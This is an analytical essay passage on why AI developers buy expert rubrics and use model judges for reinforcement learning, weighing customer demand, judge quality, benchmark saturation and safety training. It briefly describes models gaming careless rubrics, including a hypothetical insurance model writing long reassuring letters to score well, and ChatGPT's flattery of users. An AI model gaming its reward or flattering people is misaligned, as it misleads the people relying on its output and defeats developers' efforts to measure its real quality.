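Spending on experts also covers tasks with checkable answers. In Reboot's *Training large language models on my loved ones' data*, a contractor describes mathematicians who write problems with definite answers and correct a model's reasoning at the first wrong line. The advertised rate was $50 an hour, but half the tasks were reviewing other people's problems for $25. Total spending on experts is therefore a poor measure of how much training relies on judgement.

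### Other reasons to use rubrics and judges

Developers may have adopted rubric training because model judges became good enough to use. Some inexpensive judges now agree with much stronger models on most rubric criteria. If better judges were the whole explanation, rubric training would spread to each field as soon as a model could grade it, whether or not anyone paid for the work. Developers would also avoid valuable fields that judges grade badly, whereas if demand drove the choice, they would try those fields anyway.

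Mercor hired writers from the Harvard Lampoon, a student humour magazine, to write jokes and rubrics that would make a model funnier. But people disagree about what is funny, and Foody told Gold that Mercor would need experts on how humour varies from place to place. Someone was evidently willing to pay for this work before there was a reliable way to grade it. This fits the idea that customer demand drives the choice of reward better than the idea that the quality of judges does, though one project in a minor field is weak evidence.

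Developers may also be running out of hard checkable tests. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the revised Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a very difficult mathematics benchmark, and that Epoch AI declared the tier saturated that September. If this shortage were why developers use rubrics, they would turn to them after their models had mastered the checkable tasks, and return to checkable tasks when someone wrote harder ones.

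The dates don't fit well with the idea that labs turned to rubrics and model judges because they had run out of hard maths problems. OpenAI used rubrics to train deep research by early 2025, and Moonshot trained Kimi K2 using the model's judgements of its own writing later that year. When FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level maths problems, appeared in July 2025, the best score on it was about 5%.

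Individual training tasks stop being useful much sooner than a whole field does. One person told Barber and Denain that a developer might discard a task once the model passes it about 70% of the time. But the linguist's project shows that the same happens to rubric tasks. Developers therefore have a good reason to keep buying new tasks of every kind, and a weaker reason to prefer unverifiable ones.

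Developers also need rewards based on judgement to train a model's character and make it safe. If this were the main reason they use such rewards, they would write criteria for qualities that customers don't ask for, and sometimes for ones that customers dislike. Anthropic wrote criteria for qualities customers weren't asking for with Constitutional AI in 2022, before agents could do much office work.

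More recently, *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026), a 404 Media investigation based on leaked documents, reported that OpenAI is hiring hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations. For each prompt, a contractor summarises what the user seems to want, then rates and critiques several possible replies. The documents show contractors training ChatGPT to be less sycophantic and to stop presenting itself as human.

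The users who tried the April 2025 update liked a flattering model, so a company that trained only on user approval would not pay people to give flattery lower ratings. But one of the guides also calls for replies that are helpful, accurate and "appropriately warm", which customers do want. A single rating can both discourage flattery and serve customer demand, so its existence doesn't show which purpose came first.

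Finally, researchers study rubrics without having any customers. For example, the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit, helped build the research agent DR Tulu. Published work largely clusters around rubrics that are free to use, as it would if curiosity and convenience explained it. Medicine dominates the training experiments because HealthBench and RubricHub are public, while law and finance, two of the fields Mercor's customers ask for most, appear far less often. Such research makes rubric training easier to adopt, but it can't explain why companies spend hundreds of millions of dollars on expert work.

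These explanations are compatible. Better judges made the method affordable, and developers already knew it from safety training. Customers seem to influence which subjects developers choose more than whether developers use judged rewards at all.

### Research by companies that sell the data

Companies that sell expert data or related services wrote several of the main papers on rubric rewards. Researchers at Scale AI wrote *Rubrics as Rewards*, *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* and *Rubric Dropout*. Surge AI produced the study of expert rubrics by Mehta and colleagues, and Handshake AI helped produce the study of cheap graders.

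Critical findings can also be good for business. A paper showing that models exploit careless rubrics gives developers a reason to buy careful ones, and one showing that a cheap grader is good enough leaves them more money to spend on tasks. Surge AI has the most to gain from its own finding, that expert rubrics improve a model.

Some of Scale AI's results go against its interest as a seller of human expertise. Gunjal and colleagues' best generated rubrics, for example, slightly outperformed physicians' rubrics. Ryu and colleagues also found that rubric training can make medical answers worse, so that finding does not depend on Scale AI alone.

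Developers apparently want rubric data even when no supplier is selling it to them, which counts against the explanation that they buy rubrics because suppliers promote them. OpenAI is building its own team to produce human data, according to Kourabi and Patel, and xAI has recruited its own AI tutors from the start. One founder told Barber and Denain that developers had recently brought substantially more of this work in-house.

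Sellers also shape what outsiders believe about prices. Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, by a company that sells training tasks, estimates that a model makes 64 attempts at a task, each using 500,000 tokens at $15 per million:

64 × 0.5 million tokens × $15 per million tokens = $480

If a developer reuses the task five times, the computing costs $2,400. Mechanize concludes that developers should spend more on each task, because a poor task wastes that computing. The arithmetic is sound, but the numbers of tokens and reuses are assumptions. With 50,000 tokens per attempt, the computing would cost $240, and a $2,000 task would look expensive.

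### What could weaken the pressure

Developers have their own reason to want robust rewards, whatever customers ask for, because training on weak ones wastes computing. The people Barber and Denain interviewed consistently named resistance to reward hacking as the most important quality in a task, and one said it takes "many many iterations" to achieve. Customer demand may push developers towards work that is hard to grade, but they still don't want to buy a grader that a model can fool.

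One way to satisfy both wishes is to turn an open-ended task into one that a program can check. For example, if an agent works in a copy of a company's software, a program can test whether it updated the right customer's record. Kourabi and Patel report that copies of websites often cost about $20,000 each and that OpenAI has bought hundreds of them. One person told Barber and Denain that a good copy of a complex product such as Slack costs around $300,000. A researcher at an AI company complained that many cheap copies are too buggy to be useful.

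In the talk *Reinforcement Learning without Verifiable Rewards*, Brown (2026), a researcher at the training company Prime Intellect, discusses another source of answers, the changes that programmers made to real code. Methods that learn from such sources cover only the part of a job that software can check.

Customers who measure results could also change what developers reward. PYMNTS's *Mercor Raises $750 Million for AI Training Platform* (2026) quotes Foody on a plan to help businesses evaluate what their agents can do, what they cost and how to improve them. Foody says that more companies are training their own models and that Mercor now has over 100 customers. Demand is closest to being a direct cause when a company trains its own model, because the business that wants the work also chooses the reward.

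Such a business also bears the consequences of its model's mistakes. Suppose an insurer trains a model to write letters about rejected claims, and the model learns to satisfy the rubric with long, reassuring letters. If more customers then appeal, the insurer can compare the appeals with the scores and see that something is wrong. A chatbot developer seldom sees what happens after a user takes the chatbot's advice.

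That protection depends on a measure the training did not use. Sequoia Capital's *Building the GitHub for RL Environments* presents using one environment for both evaluation and training as an advantage. If an insurer bought both from one supplier with the same rubrics, the scores would rise even if the letters got worse, and the insurer would see the decline only in the number of appeals.

A public failure can also make a developer more cautious. After the complaints and lawsuits over GPT-4o, OpenAI has a strong reason to pay for ratings that penalize flattery. Those ratings still depend on judgement, so they may make the reward more robust without making the work any easier to check. They also create a new privacy risk. The contractors don't see usernames, but Cox reports that the conversations can contain sensitive details, and OpenAI acknowledges that its privacy filter misses some.

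Bad publicity has done little to reduce the buying. Mercor suffered a security breach in March 2026 that put customers and contractors at risk, and Meta suspended its work with the company indefinitely. Outlook Business reports that OpenAI and Anthropic remained customers and that Mercor's sales kept rising.

### Evidence that would separate the explanations

Developers hold most of the records that would settle this question. Comparing their spending on rubrics for each occupation with their revenue from each industry would show whether rubrics follow customer demand or are spread evenly across the economy, as they should be if developers want variety. Public events could also help, because developers would react differently to the same change under each explanation.

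| Event | What each explanation predicts |
|---|---|
| A much better judge appears while customers stay the same | If judges are the cause, rubric training spreads to fields with little revenue. If demand is, it grows mainly where customers pay |
| Someone publishes a large supply of hard checkable tasks | If exhausted tests are the cause, spending on rubrics falls. If demand is, it continues |
| Users prefer a habit that a developer considers harmful | If character training is the cause, the developer keeps penalising the habit even as users leave. If demand is, it relents |
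| A developer with nothing to sell trains a large model | If demand is the cause, it buys few rubrics for office work. If variety is, it buys many |

None of these events would be a perfect test, because a developer may buy rubrics for customers it hopes to win. Losing an existing customer would be more informative. Anthropic depends heavily on five customers, and contracts for expert work typically last at least three months. If one of the five left, orders for rubrics in its line of work might fall once the current contracts ended. If orders in other fields held steady, that drop would be hard to explain by better judges or exhausted benchmarks.
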